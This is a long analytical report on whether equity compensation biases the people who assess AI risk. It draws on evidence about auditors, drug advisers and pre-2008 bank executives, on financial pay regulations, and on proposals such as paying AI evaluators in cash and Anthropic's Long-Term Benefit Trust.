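| 2 | Internal auditors | Yes | Accounts and internal controls | Mixed results on leniency; higher fees from external auditors |
| 3 | Drug advisers | No | Uncertain benefits and harms | More votes for the sponsor in some analyses, fewer in another |
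| 4 | Audit committee members | Partly, through fees and options | Accounts | More corrected accounts |
| 5 | Analysts | No | What shares are worth | Higher price predictions, but more informative recommendations |

The best evidence that equity weakens oversight comes from the group most like AI risk staff, but it rests mainly on one imprecise estimate. The results for internal auditors are too mixed to support or contradict it, and the drug studies differ even on the direction of the effect. Evidence on audit committees and analysts adds less, because those groups are less like AI risk staff and the researchers had weaker ways to separate the effect of the stake from whatever led people to hold it.

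As in the experiments, leniency seems to depend on how clear the evidence is, appearing mostly where nobody can quickly prove the judgment wrong. Highly paid general counsel allowed aggressive accounting but not violations of accounting rules, and bank analysts inflated growth forecasts more than earnings forecasts.

A shared bias affects votes as well as averaged ratings. On the average drug committee in Pham-Kanter's data, only 13% of members had a financial interest in the company under review, according to The Incidental Economist's *Doctors’ Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest*. Suppose eleven people decide by majority, each with an independent 50% chance of voting to approve. If one of them has a financial tie that raises her chance to 60%, the committee's chance of approving rises from 50% to 52%. If all eleven have such a tie, it rises to 75%. At an AI company, nearly everyone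 who works on a risk report is likely to own shares.

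## Bank shareholdings before 2008, and rules on what overseers may own

Before the 2008 financial crisis, the heads of large American banks had a lot of their own money invested in the banks they ran. Many economists approved, because someone who would lose a fortune if the bank failed has a strong reason to watch its risks. The same argument supports paying AI staff in equity. The crisis tested this argument, and regulators then wrote detailed rules on how much of a banker's pay should come in shares and when the banker may sell them.

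### What bank chiefs owned when the crisis began

Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, collected the pay and shareholdings of 95 chief executives at the end of 2006. The median chief held shares and options worth $35.6 million, more than eight times a year's pay, and 21 held over $100 million. James Cayne of Bear Stearns had $1.06 billion at stake and Richard Fuld of Lehman Brothers had $911.5 million. Companies that set a minimum shareholding typically required shares worth three to five times base salary, but the median chief owned shares worth more than 25 times base salary.

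The researchers compared these stakes with the banks' results from July 2007 to December 2008. They measured a stake by how much the chief would gain if the share price rose 1%, which was about $0.5 million for the median chief. After allowing for each bank's size, its share return in 2006 and its book value relative to its market price, they found that banks whose chiefs had more at stake did worse. A stake about 4.7 times as large (one standard deviation on the logarithmic scale they used) went with a share return 9.6 percentage points lower. The return on equity, which is profit as a percentage of shareholders' capital, was 10.5 points lower. The results were much the same when they left out the investment banks, including Cayne's and Fuld's.

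This is good evidence against the idea that big stakes made banks safer, but weaker evidence that they made banks more dangerous. A bank that had spent several years taking fashionable risks would have had a high share price by 2006, so its chief would have had a valuable stake even if the stake had never influenced him. The percentage of the bank that a chief owned, unlike the dollar value of his stake, had no reliable link with share returns. The holdings of the next four highest-paid executives had no reliable link either. Cash bonuses and stock options, which critics had blamed for reckless risk-taking, also had no reliable link with returns once the researchers allowed for other differences between banks.

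Fahlenbrach and Stulz suggest that bank chief executives with large shareholdings took risks that looked profitable for shareholders but turned out badly. But a gamble can be good for a bank's shareholders and bad for everyone else. Suppose a bank has $100 billion in assets and owes $95 billion to depositors and lenders, which leaves $5 billion for its shareholders. It takes a gamble that is equally likely to gain or lose $10 billion. If the gamble succeeds, the shareholders have $15 billion. If it fails, they have nothing, and depositors, lenders or the government's deposit insurer bear the other $5 billion of the loss. The shareholders end up with $7.5 billion on average, 50% more than they started with, although the gamble gains nothing on average.

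That gamble will tempt a chief executive who thinks like a shareholder. But one who has most of his wealth in the bank's shares may refuse it because he can't afford to lose everything. Fahlenbrach and Stulz acknowledge that a large stake can also make a chief executive more cautious in this way.

### What executives at Bear Stearns and Lehman took out

Bear Stearns sold itself to JPMorgan in an emergency deal in March 2008, and Lehman went bankrupt that September. Cayne and Fuld lost fortunes, which some commentators took as proof that pay hadn't driven their risk-taking. In *The Wages of Failure* (2010), Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann tested this by adding up what the top five executives at each firm had received since 2000, apart from their salaries. The table gives their estimates in January 2009 dollars.

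| Top five executives, 2000–2008 | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses | $327 million | $164 million |
| Net proceeds from selling shares | $1,106 million | $850 million |
| Value left after the collapse | $29 million | Nothing |
| Total received | $1,462 million | $1,014 million |
| Value of their holdings at the start of 2000 | $798 million | $601 million |
| Gain over the period | $664 million | $413 million |

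Shareholders who kept their shares throughout lost most of their money, while both groups of executives finished hundreds of millions of dollars ahead. The true gains may be larger, because the researchers counted pay as zero in years with no data. Bear Stearns had based its 2006 bonuses partly on a 37% rise in its share price. Neither firm's pay terms required anyone to return a bonus when its share price collapsed.

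Both firms made executives wait five years before they could sell their share awards, but most of these executives had been there so long that every year they could sell another award from five years earlier. Executives at both firms sold shares in every year of the period. Lehman also granted options that executives could exercise as soon as the share price passed certain levels, which usually happened within a year.

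Between 2000 and 2007, the Lehman executives sold 23.5 million shares, and they still held 18.8 million in 2008. The Bear Stearns executives sold 8.1 million and held 6.8 million. These counts leave out one executive at each firm who had left by 2008. Unlike either group as a whole, Cayne sold fewer shares than he kept, 2.7 million against 5.7 million.

Many executives also kept their shares and lost heavily. Cayne sold shares for $61 million that had been worth $963 million at their peak in January 2007. Fuld's shares lost $931 million from their peak. In the larger group that Fahlenbrach and Stulz studied, the average chief lost $31.5 million on shares between the end of 2006 and the end of 2008, and the median chief lost $5.1 million. More than three quarters reported no sales, whereas chiefs who saw the crisis coming would surely have sold. The researchers also searched for hedges, contracts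 that protect a shareholder against a fall in the share price, and found none.

Bebchuk and colleagues agree that the executives didn't foresee the collapse, but focus on decisions made years earlier, such as moving heavily into mortgage securities. Executives who sell some shares every year gain from anything that raises this year's price, so they may accept a higher chance of ruin at an unknown later date. Bhagat and Bolton (2011) call this the managerial incentives hypothesis. In their version, the extra risk benefits executives at the expense of long-term shareholders.

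Bebchuk and colleagues admit that their figures don't show whether the executives acted on this incentive. Executives who saw no danger would have behaved the same way under any pay scheme.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different years. Executives could have sold steadily from 2000 onward without rushing to sell in 2007. The money they had already taken out is also weak evidence of how much they still stood to lose in 2007. Cayne had about a billion dollars at risk at the start of that year, but his bank collapsed anyway.

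### What early sales do to a stake

Shares give their owner a reason to prevent a disaster only if she expects to hold them when it happens. In the earlier example, a delay cost a tester less than a launch only if the chance of disaster was above 12.5%. That threshold rises to about 23% if she first sells 45% of her shares, and to about 28% if she sells 56%, as the Lehman executives did.

Tender offers let AI staff sell early in the same way. If a company holds one every year, its leaders always stand to gain from a high share price in the near future. They also keep the proceeds if the company later fails. An occasional sale with a low limit weakens the restraint less. Anthropic's 2025 buyback let each person sell at most 20% of their shares, so everyone who took part still had at least 80% of their holding at risk.

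Testers who sell their shares early have less money to lose by giving a warning. A company may therefore have good reason to let its testers sell early and make its chief executive wait. Neither bank study looked at risk managers, so the crisis provides little direct evidence on whether owning shares made them more lenient.

### The international principles of 2009

After the crisis, regulators set pay rules for people who take risks and for those who check them. In April 2009 the Financial Stability Forum, a group of financial authorities from the main economies, published nine principles in its *FSF Principles for Sound Compensation Practices*. According to that document, more than 80% of market participants in several surveys thought that pay practices had helped risks build up. Most boards had treated pay as largely unrelated to risk.

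One principle covers financial and risk control staff, whom bank regulators call control functions. They must have enough authority, and their pay must be "independent of the business areas they oversee". The Forum explained that these employees help produce the measures of risk and profit that determine other people's bonuses. A controller whose pay rose with a trading desk's profits would have a reason to accept flattering figures from the desk.

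The problem is worst where nobody can check the figures quickly. Banks use models to value products that have no market price, and faulty assumptions in a model may not come to light for years. The traders who sell the product may also influence the model. The Forum also warned against paying controllers too little, because banks would attract weaker candidates and colleagues might not respect the controllers' authority.

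The Forum soon became the Financial Stability Board, or FSB, and in September the FSB (2009) issued more detailed standards for significant financial institutions. Risk and compliance staff should be judged mainly on how well they do their own jobs, and other departments should have no say in their pay. The standards on shares apply to senior executives and anyone else whose actions materially affect the firm's risks:

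- A substantial part of their pay should be variable, meaning that it isn't fixed in advance.
- The firm should defer 40% to 60% of the variable pay for at least three years, and more for the most senior people.
- More than half of the variable pay should come in shares or similar instruments, with limits on how soon staff can sell them.
- The firm should cancel unvested awards if it or the person's business line does badly.
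- Staff must not use hedges or insurance to protect themselves against losing this money.

### A risk officer who must take shares

These standards conflict when the person in charge of checking risk is also a senior executive. Suppose Ines is the chief risk officer of a bank and earns a bonus of $400,000. The bank bases the amount on whether her warnings were timely and accurate, not on the trading desk's profits. But because she is a senior executive, the bank should pay more than half of the bonus in shares, say $220,000, and hold back about $240,000 of the total for at least three years.

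From then on, the value of her shares depends on the whole bank, including the desk she checks. If she holds four such awards, worth $880,000, and reports a problem that lowers the share price by 5%, she loses $44,000. The rules make the size of her award independent of the business she checks, but not its later value. This matters less at a bank with many businesses, and likewise for Google DeepMind's staff, who hold shares in the whole of Alphabet.

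The possibility of losing awards also affects risk staff. Ines has a reason to be careful before she approves a new product, because the bank could cancel her shares if the product fails. Once she has approved it, she has a reason not to look too closely for her own mistake. To offset this, the bank would need to treat her better for reporting an error than for missing it.

The 2009 texts leave some room to avoid the conflict. The Forum expected the mix of cash and shares to vary with a person's role, and the FSB standards allow other non-cash instruments where appropriate. A bank could therefore argue that its chief risk officer should receive less of her bonus in shares than its head of trading.

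### Whom the European and British rules cover

Most countries that adopted the principles applied the same rules to controllers and risk-takers. According to the FSB's *Thematic Review on Compensation* (2010), the rules generally covered at least senior management, people who take material risks, and staff with important risk management and control jobs. Argentina, the Netherlands and the UK covered everyone with significant variable pay. Switzerland's rules were mandatory only for six banks and five insurers with more than 2 billion francs of capital, but they covered all employees at those firms, with stricter terms for more senior people.

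The European Union's Capital Requirements Directive applies some pay rules to all bank staff and stricter ones to a smaller group. The European Banking Authority's *Final report on Guidelines on sound remuneration policies under Directive 2013/36/EU* (2021) calls this group "identified staff", meaning people whose work has a material impact on the bank's risks. The directive includes managers of control functions in this group, so the stricter rules cover a head of risk but usually not a junior analyst on her team.

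Identified staff must receive at least half of their variable pay in shares or similar instruments. The bank must defer at least 40% of variable pay for four or five years, or at least 60% if the amount is particularly high. The bank can later cancel or recover variable pay. Small banks are exempt from the rules on deferral and instruments, as are staff whose variable pay is no more than €50,000 and no more than a third of their total pay.

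Two other EU rules limit how much a risk officer can have at stake. Under the guidelines, control staff should receive mostly fixed pay. The directive caps variable pay at the amount of fixed pay, or at twice that if shareholders approve. Approval requires a 66% majority if at least half of the shares are represented at the vote, and 75% otherwise.

A head of risk with fixed pay of €300,000 could therefore receive at most €300,000 more without a shareholder vote. The bank would have to pay at least €150,000 of that in shares. By comparison, Marta, the AI tester in the earlier examples, has a gain of $20.4 million on her options. The cap probably protects the risk officer's judgment more than the rule that the bank must set the officer's bonus independently of the trading desk does.

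The directive also lets banks pay staff in certain bonds that lose value if the bank gets into serious trouble. Their owners have a reason to avoid a disaster but gain much less than shareholders from a successful gamble. These bonds would suit a risk officer better than shares, although she might still fear that bad news would lower their price.

In the UK, the rules cover "material risk takers" at banks and other firms that both the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervise. The regulators proposed looser rules in November 2024 and published the final version in October 2025. The regulators aimed to cover fewer people and give firms more responsibility for identifying them, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* (2025).

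The largest change shortened how long people must wait. For higher-paid senior managers, the maximum deferral had been seven years, followed by a retention period of six to twelve months when they still couldn't sell the shares, according to the Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025*. The Bank of England's *PS21/25* (2025) shows that the regulators first proposed five years for senior managers and four for everyone else, before settling on four for everyone.

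| | Old rules | Proposal of 2024 | Final rules of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior managers with the longest wait | 7 years | 5 years | 4 years |
| Other material risk takers | 5 years in the case the regulators wanted to shorten | 4 years | 4 years |
| When a senior manager's award starts to vest | After 3 years in some roles | Gradually from the award | Gradually from the award |

If an award vests in equal yearly parts, a senior manager would have received the shares in years three to seven under the old timetable, after an average wait of five years. Under the new one, the shares vest in years one to four, after an average of two and a half. The reform makes it easier for a risk officer to reduce her conflict of interest, but it also lets the executives who take the risks sell their shares sooner, the problem that worried Bebchuk and colleagues.

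Banks with calendar-year accounts had to apply the new rules from January 2026. *UK bankers remuneration reform*, a briefing from the law firm A&O Shearman, notes that they could also apply some of the changes immediately to unvested awards from earlier years. A bank could therefore release shares early, before the outcome of the risks behind the award was known.

The regulators kept some pressure on senior managers by encouraging firms to make bonuses reflect failures of risk management as well as successes, and to consider how well a senior manager has dealt with the PRA's supervisory priorities. This could help a risk officer if the regulator wants tougher checks, because part of her bonus would depend on carrying them out.

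### American guidance and an unfinished rule

The United States has relied more on supervisors' judgment. Four federal agencies (the OCC, Federal Reserve, FDIC and OTS) issued *Guidance on Sound Incentive Compensation Policies* (2010) to help ensure that incentive pay at banking organisations doesn't encourage imprudent risks. It covers senior executives, other employees who could expose the bank to material losses, and groups of employees, such as loan officers, who could do so together. It sets no minimum proportion of pay in shares.

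Under a separate part of the guidance, the incentive pay of risk and control staff shouldn't depend substantially on the financial results of the units they review. Like the international standards, this keeps the trading desk's profits out of a controller's bonus calculation but doesn't stop the bank from paying that bonus in its own shares.

Section 956 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal regulators to ban incentive pay that encourages inappropriate risks at financial institutions with at least $1 billion in assets. The regulators proposed a rule in 2011 and a stricter one in 2016, but finalized neither. The 2016 version would have required the largest institutions to defer 60% of top executives' incentive pay, in most cases for four years, and to keep the right to recover it for seven years after it vested. Some of the regulators proposed that version again in 2024, but the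 Federal Reserve did not join them.

### Overseers who may not own the shares

Regulators treat outside overseers differently. A US auditor who works on a company's accounts may not own any of its shares, and neither may the auditor's spouse, dependants or accounting firm. The SEC's independence rules extend the ban to people who supervise the audit and to partners in the lead partner's office, even if they never see the accounts. Making auditors wait five years to sell wouldn't solve the problem, because they would still have a reason to want a high price at the end of that time.

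Some government agencies ban their staff from owning shares in the industries they regulate. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear power plants, publishes a list of companies whose securities many of its employees may not hold. The FDA bars employees who must file financial disclosure reports from holding shares in companies whose business it significantly regulates. Both bans generally cover spouses and minor children, since employees could otherwise transfer their shares to them.

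The FDA's ban doesn't cover the outside experts who vote on its advisory committees. They are covered by the general federal law on conflicts of interest, which bars them from taking part in matters that affect their own finances unless the agency grants a waiver or an exemption applies. The agency makes exceptions because it sometimes needs expertise that is hard to find among people without ties to industry. These exceptions have allowed researchers to compare the votes of advisers who had financial ties with those of advisers who didn't.

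The table shows how the rules differ for insiders and outsiders.

| Rule | Who is covered | What happens with shares |
|---|---|---|
| FSB standards | Senior executives and others with a material effect on risk | More than half of variable pay in shares or similar instruments, with deferral |
| EU directive | Identified staff, including managers of control functions | At least half of variable pay in shares or similar instruments, with deferral |
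| UK rules of 2025 | Material risk takers at firms that both regulators supervise | Shares allowed, with at least four years' deferral of part of the bonus |
| US guidance of 2010 | Executives and other staff who can expose a bank to material losses | No minimum or ban |
| US auditor rules | The audit team, its supervisors and some other partners | No shares in the client |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission and FDA | Many employees, usually with their spouses and minor children | No shares in listed or significantly regulated companies |

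### Why regulators defer shares for some people and ban them for others

Deferred shares are meant to change the risks bankers take. A trader can earn a large bonus this year from a position that fails three years later. If much of the bonus is in shares she can't sell for four years, she bears part of the loss. A bank failure is one of the main harms regulators want to prevent, and it would also make her shares worthless, so her financial interest overlaps with the public's.

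An auditor takes no risks on the client's behalf, so there is nothing for deferred shares to improve. Her opinion is valuable because investors can trust it without repeating her work. If she owned shares in the client, investors could not easily tell whether they had influenced her, even if she judged the accounts perfectly. The same applies to a nuclear inspector, who could lose money by ordering a plant to close if she owned shares in its operator.

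A ban is also a small burden for outsiders, because an auditor can still invest in thousands of companies that she doesn't audit. But a bank employee depends on the bank for her salary and future career, so selling her shares removes only part of her interest in its success. Banks would also object that a ban makes it harder to compete for staff, though they could make up the difference in cash.

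Risk officers judge other people's decisions, as auditors do, but they work for the company and help decide what it does. Bank regulators have mostly responded by controlling how banks set risk officers' bonuses and, in the EU, by keeping those bonuses small compared with salaries. They did not ban risk officers from owning shares, and they required banks to pay many senior risk officers part of any large bonus in shares or similar instruments.

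## Proposals to pay AI overseers without equity

Regulators let bank risk officers hold their employer's shares but forbid auditors to own shares in a client. In a 2024 online post, Adam Scholl argued in effect that AI companies should treat their own risk evaluators more like auditors. He wanted companies to pay them in cash, because evaluators who hold equity risk losing a huge sum by raising the alarm. Scholl later asked Carlsmith why he was comfortable accepting shares.

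Scholl saw this as a basic precaution. People worried about AI used to debate elaborate designs, such as systems that only answer questions or run inside a sealed box, but companies now connect models they barely understand to the internet. He suspected that making AI safe is hard, but thought that even if it is easy, humanity might not survive unless companies get the basics right.

### Does a warning carry more weight if it costs something?

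The strongest objection came from a commenter who had already suggested something similar to other people. If evaluators hold as much equity as their colleagues, a warning that would lower the share price is a costly signal, one they are unlikely to send unless they believe it. An evaluator with no shares loses nothing when the price falls, so colleagues can more easily dismiss her as overcautious.

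Suppose Marta tests 100 models for her company, of which 10 are dangerous. If she is paid in cash, she warns about 9 of the dangerous models and 9 of the safe ones, so half her warnings are right. If she holds shares, she warns only when she is very sure, and flags 5 dangerous models and 1 safe one. Five in six of these warnings are right, so managers have good reason to take them more seriously. If they act on 90% of them, they stop 4.5 dangerous models on average. If Marta were paid in cash, managers would have to act on more than half of her warnings to stop more dangerous models than that, and they would also hold back more safe ones.

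These invented numbers show what the disagreement depends on. Equity helps only if colleagues' extra respect for a shareholder's warnings outweighs the loss of the warnings she never gives. Colleagues also need to know roughly what she stands to lose. The commenter acknowledged that the signal might be weaker if she obviously didn't care about money, though that could make people trust her for a different reason.

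The commenter also argued that if the company treats evaluators as ordinary employees, colleagues will feel some loyalty to them and may accept an unwelcome decision more readily. If it pays them separately, colleagues may see them as a rival group. But an evaluator's closeness to her colleagues could also bias what she tells them. In the E-Settle experiments, agents on a flat fee leaned towards their clients about as much as agents who gained from the price.

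Another participant thought the objection was backwards. In their view, an evaluator should ideally estimate the risk objectively, and the company should then take action it has decided on in advance. If the outcome depends on how loyal she seems or how much she loses by giving the warning, the company's system for managing risk is already broken. The commenter agreed, but didn't expect AI companies to have such a good system and thought it was hard to specify the right actions in advance.

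Events since then have made the objection somewhat stronger. Anthropic has dropped its unconditional promise to pause, so its evaluators now depend more on persuasion. But outside reviewers such as METR can now back up an evaluator's warning, which gives her colleagues a reason to believe it regardless of her finances. The commenter who raised the objection still concluded that AI companies should pay risk evaluators in cash.

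### Who counts as an evaluator?

Scholl's post described the conflict of interest as affecting nearly all staff, but proposed paying only risk evaluators in cash instead of equity. Asked whether the two groups were the same, he said there were far fewer evaluators. He wasn't sure who had the most influence over risk assessments, but thought the obvious candidates were company leaders, safety staff and red-teamers, who try to make models misbehave.

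Including the leaders makes the proposal much harder to carry out. A company can easily change the pay of a tester it is about to hire, but its leaders may already own a lot of stock. Jared Kaplan, the Anthropic co-founder who became its Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, held about 242 million shares in September 2026, according to Financial Express. They were worth about $20 billion at the listing price, so no salary could make up for giving them away, and selling them all at once could lower the share price. If the company paid only its testers in cash, the conflict of interest would remain with the leaders, who have far more say over releases than testers do.

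One commenter thought it mattered most that some people, including board members and researchers, had both the technical knowledge to judge a model and the power to act. The commenter would have felt much safer if no technical or policy staff held equity, because more people would then look at the problem without a reason to see it favourably, but worried that this would cost too much.

Any line between staff who can hold equity and staff who can't would also create borderline cases. A researcher who builds models might spend three months helping with a risk report and then go back to her old team. If she has to give up equity for those three months, she may refuse to help. One participant expected this kind of problem, but still thought companies needed to define who was responsible for risk decisions.

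### What cash would cost

Another commenter estimated that mid-level engineers and researchers at the large AI companies earned $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two thirds of it in equity. Replacing that equity with cash for 1,000 people would cost up to $600 million a year. Others replied that only a small fraction of staff work on evaluations. At the same rate, replacing the equity of a team of 50 would cost about $30 million a year.

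Salaries have risen since then. Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that Anthropic was offering staff software engineers base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000. If these engineers also get two thirds of their pay in equity, that equity is worth $640,000 to $810,000 a year, and replacing it for 50 testers would cost $32 million to $40.5 million a year. Testers may earn less than these engineers, or the proportion of equity may now be higher. But even if equity came to five times the top salary, replacing it would cost about $101 million a year.

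Anthropic could easily afford the $40.5 million a year. According to Mowshowitz, it had $131 billion on hand when it filed its prospectus, so the annual expense is about 0.03% of that. A young company with little cash could sell a few more shares to investors and pay its testers with the proceeds, which would dilute existing shareholders about as much as giving the testers shares of the same value.

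Recruits may be less willing than the finance department to accept cash in place of equity, because early staff gained so much from theirs. Marta's 250,000 options covered shares worth $325,000 when she received them in 2024, so the company would have owed her at most that much in cash, spread over four years. Her options later showed a gain of $20.4 million. A recruit in late 2026 gives up much less by taking cash. For her shares to rise as much as Marta's did, about 64 times, Anthropic would have to be worth about $96 trillion, close to the world's yearly economic output.

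### Replacing shares with cash

Paying new recruits in cash prevents a conflict of interest from forming, but it does little to reduce the conflict for staff who already have shares. If Marta's company paid her only in cash from now on, she would keep her 250,000 options and lose just as much by calling for a delay. To remove her conflict, the company would also have to deal with those options.

The company could let her sell her vested options when she takes on a risk role, and replace the 100,000 unvested ones with cash of the same value, about $8.2 million, paid on the same schedule. She would then have no stake in the share price. But she would still lose the unpaid cash if she left or was dismissed, so she would have as much reason to keep quiet as before. To remove that reason, the company would have to pay her the remaining money even if she left, except after serious misconduct. Much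 would then depend on who decides what counts as misconduct, as the argument over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows.

The table uses the earlier assumptions that a delay would lower the share price by 10%, that Marta has a 20% chance of causing one, and that she has a 5% chance of losing her job if she speaks up. It does not include tax.

| Arrangement | Expected loss through the share price | Expected loss from forfeiting unvested pay |
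|---|---|---|
| She keeps all her options | $415,000 | $408,000 |
| She sells her vested options | $166,000 | $408,000 |
| She also gets cash for the unvested ones, on the same schedule | None | $408,000 |
| The company must pay that cash even if she leaves | None | Close to none |

Paying overseers in cash has the best experimental support of any arrangement for keeping their judgment unbiased. In the experiment by Magilke and colleagues, students without stock-like pay were the most objective committee members. The E-Settle results are a reason not to expect too much from cash pay, though. Marta would still have a salary, colleagues and perhaps a promotion to protect, and she would still be judging her own employer's model.

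A bolder proposal in the thread was to pay evaluators nothing until solid proof showed they were right, then give them a huge prize. One commenter pointed out that this would exclude competent people who had no other income, and that an evaluator short of money would be easier to influence. An unpaid evaluator may also be getting rewards from elsewhere. A prize only for confirmed dangers would itself bias evaluators, because they would gain nothing by correctly finding a model safe.

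### Selling shares on entering a risk role

A compulsory sale deals with the vested shares of experienced staff, who know the models best and usually own the most. The sale should happen before the employee sees any test results, because otherwise she might trade on inside information or delay a finding until after the sale. At Anthropic, the lock-up and the trading-plan rules mean that most staff couldn't sell everything before spring 2027 unless the company and its banks made an exception.

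An employee forced to sell her shares may owe a large tax bill years earlier than she had planned. US law lets many federal officials defer capital gains tax when ethics rules require them to sell an investment, if they move the money into government bonds or diversified funds. A company could compensate its testers for a similar cost, but that could amount to millions for each early employee.

The ban on auditors owning shares in their clients is a precedent for paying AI overseers without equity, but it shows only that regulators thought the conflict worth avoiding. Votes by drug committee members provide some evidence on whether financial ties bias judgment, though those ties weren't only shares. A company that adopted this rule could collect much better evidence by comparing overseers' ratings before and after they sold their shares.

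A blind trust is a weaker version of the same idea. The employee hands her shares to a trustee, who manages them without telling her what he buys or sells. This prevents her from timing sales around her own findings. But she knows what she put in, so she still has a reason to protect the share price until she learns that the trustee has sold. US ethics rules require federal officials with blind trusts to treat the original assets as their own until the trustee tells them he no longer holds them. If the shares are under a lock-up, the trustee can't sell them either.

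Marta could also put her money in a fund that owns shares in thousands of companies. If she had sold everything for $20.4 million and 2% of the fund was in Anthropic, a 10% fall in Anthropic's share price would cost her about $41,000 instead of $2.1 million. The fund protects her much less if her warning concerns AI in general. If 30% of it was in companies that depend on AI and their shares fell by 10%, she would lose about $610,000. Cash or government bonds would avoid this, though few people would want to keep all their savings in them for a whole career.

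### Shares that reward caution

Other proposals keep the equity but change what it rewards. With long-deferred shares, staff wait perhaps five years before they can sell. Bank regulators use such shares mainly to restrain people who take risks. The company can also cancel or recover awards if a decision turns out badly, which is known as clawback.

Deferral also helps when a delay lowers the share price only briefly. If Marta can't sell until 2031 and expects the price to recover within two years, a fall now costs her nothing. The experiment with 56 audit committee members supports this design, since those with long-term options were more likely to side with the auditor. But Marta would still have a reason to hide a problem that would lower the price permanently, such as a discovery that the company can't make its main product safe. Clawback could give her more reason to hide problems, as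 it could for Ines, the bank risk officer in the earlier example, by punishing her for finding her own mistakes.

Deferring share sales therefore suits the executives who decide on launches better than the testers who advise them. Lehman's executives could sell some shares every year, and a long wait before selling would have made them lose more in the collapse. But deferral would not correct for harm that never affects the share price, and no rule on share sales can make shareholders lose more money from human extinction than from bankruptcy.

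A commenter on Scholl's post suggested "windfall equity", which would pay out only if the company or the world created AI that safely brought enormous benefits. The choice between the company and the world matters a great deal. Suppose Marta would receive $10 million if anybody achieved this, and she thinks the chance is 50% if no disaster happens first. Launching now carries a 2% chance of disaster, which a delay would remove. Delaying would therefore raise her expected payment from $4.9 million to $5 million.

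Now suppose she is paid only if her own company gets there. She puts the chance of that at 40% if it launches now and no disaster follows, and at 35% if it delays, because a competitor may overtake it. Delaying would lower her expected payment from $3.92 million to $3.5 million, so she again has a financial reason to oppose a delay.

Even the better version would be hard to write into a contract. Somebody would have to decide, possibly decades later, whether AI had safely made the world better, and recruits probably wouldn't value such a distant promise much. The experiments and field studies don't test anything like this arrangement.

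### Recusal and donations

Recusal means that people with a stake take no part in a particular decision. It is cheap, but almost everyone at an AI company has a stake, and the most experienced people usually have the largest. The drug committees lost expertise after a law excluded members with conflicts of interest, which is a reason for caution here.

A company could limit this loss by letting staff who own shares run the tests and explain the results, while people without shares write the conclusions. That would guard against bias in the wording, but not in the tests. It also would not help a tester who fears dismissal.

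Pledging shares to charity addresses only an employee's selfish interest in the share price. She may still want the price to rise so that the charity receives more, and Anthropic's donation match can strengthen that interest. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged 80% of their equity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. A safety employee could reduce both interests by giving her shares to a fund that sold them at once, if the company allowed the transfer and the sale. The earlier she did this, the less the shares would influence her work.

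### Asking candidates about a stock price of zero

Anthropic asks interview candidates about its stock falling to zero for safety reasons, to try to hire people whom money would not sway. Fore quotes one candidate who admitted they would not be happy, and said they would want to do good while building a lasting business.

Interviewers may learn more about a person from a candid answer like that than from a perfect one, but it isn't clear how they score it. Some candidates reportedly pay more than $4,000 for private interview coaching, and a coach can easily teach the expected answer. Even honest candidates may misjudge themselves, as the E-Settle agents did when they estimated their own bias.

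The question may still help, because recruits learn from it that the company regards this outcome as possible. Someone who expects the shares to make her rich might then go elsewhere. It does not address current employees' bias or their fear of losing unvested equity.

### Anthropic's trustees

Anthropic applies something close to Scholl's rule to the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. When it appointed Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, as a trustee, Anthropic said that trustees hold no equity in the company, don't share in its profits and are paid only for their time and service. Companies often pay their directors in shares to align them with shareholders. When it introduced the Trust in 2023, Anthropic argued that AI could greatly help or harm people who never deal with the company, and that these people aren't represented under ordinary corporate rules.

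Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who advised on the trust's design, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trustees would at first elect one of the company's five directors and eventually three. The trustees can ask the company for any information they reasonably need, though it may withhold some, for example to protect customers' secrets. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors after consulting the company, so a trustee who wants another term needs the approval of the other trustees, not of the chief executive.

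The trustees can't dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They can replace most of the board, and a board can dismiss a chief executive. However, the directors they elect serve alongside people with very large holdings. Dario and Daniela Amodei sit on the board, and Daniela Amodei is also on the committee that handles nominations and governance, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to do that job, but exempts Anthropic because the Trust controls most of the board.

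People without a stake may also know less about the subject. The first five trustees included Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit. When Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment, it named four trustees, with experience in global health, national security, law and economics. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. The trustees can ask experts for help, but the best-informed ones work for Anthropic and probably own its shares.

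### Can the founders and staff overrule the trustees?

The founders can't simply outvote the Trust, because the single special share Anthropic gave them, Class F, carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters but none in the election of the Trust's directors. Each founder still at the company gets one vote on how to use the share, so four of the seven can decide.

However, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without its consent, and the required majority rises as the Trust gains power. Anthropic called these provisions a "failsafe" in 2023, because the Trust was an experiment that might go wrong. A paper described in Fortune (2026) compared the bodies meant to guard OpenAI's and Anthropic's missions and judged Anthropic's the better model, even though a supermajority of its investors could end the arrangement.

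The October 2026 prospectus added a special class of shares, Class E, for employees other than the founders. These shares have no financial value and carry votes only on certain limited matters. If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, the people with the most equity can overrule the overseers who have none.

If the Trust's directors voted to hold back Anthropic's best model for a year and the share price fell 30%, each founder would lose about $6 billion on paper, much of it pledged to charity, and many employees would lose millions. They might still support the Trust, since many joined because they worried about AI. But those who wanted to overrule it would have a formal way to do so, whereas OpenAI's staff in 2023 had to threaten to resign to get their chief executive back.

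When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told investors and clients that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. That may be true of the exact sequence of events, but the events at OpenAI show that overseers without equity can lose to employees who have it. Removing overseers' shares therefore protects their judgment but doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it.

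Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once most of the founders have left and their special share has lapsed. The trustees' lack of equity will then matter more than it does now.

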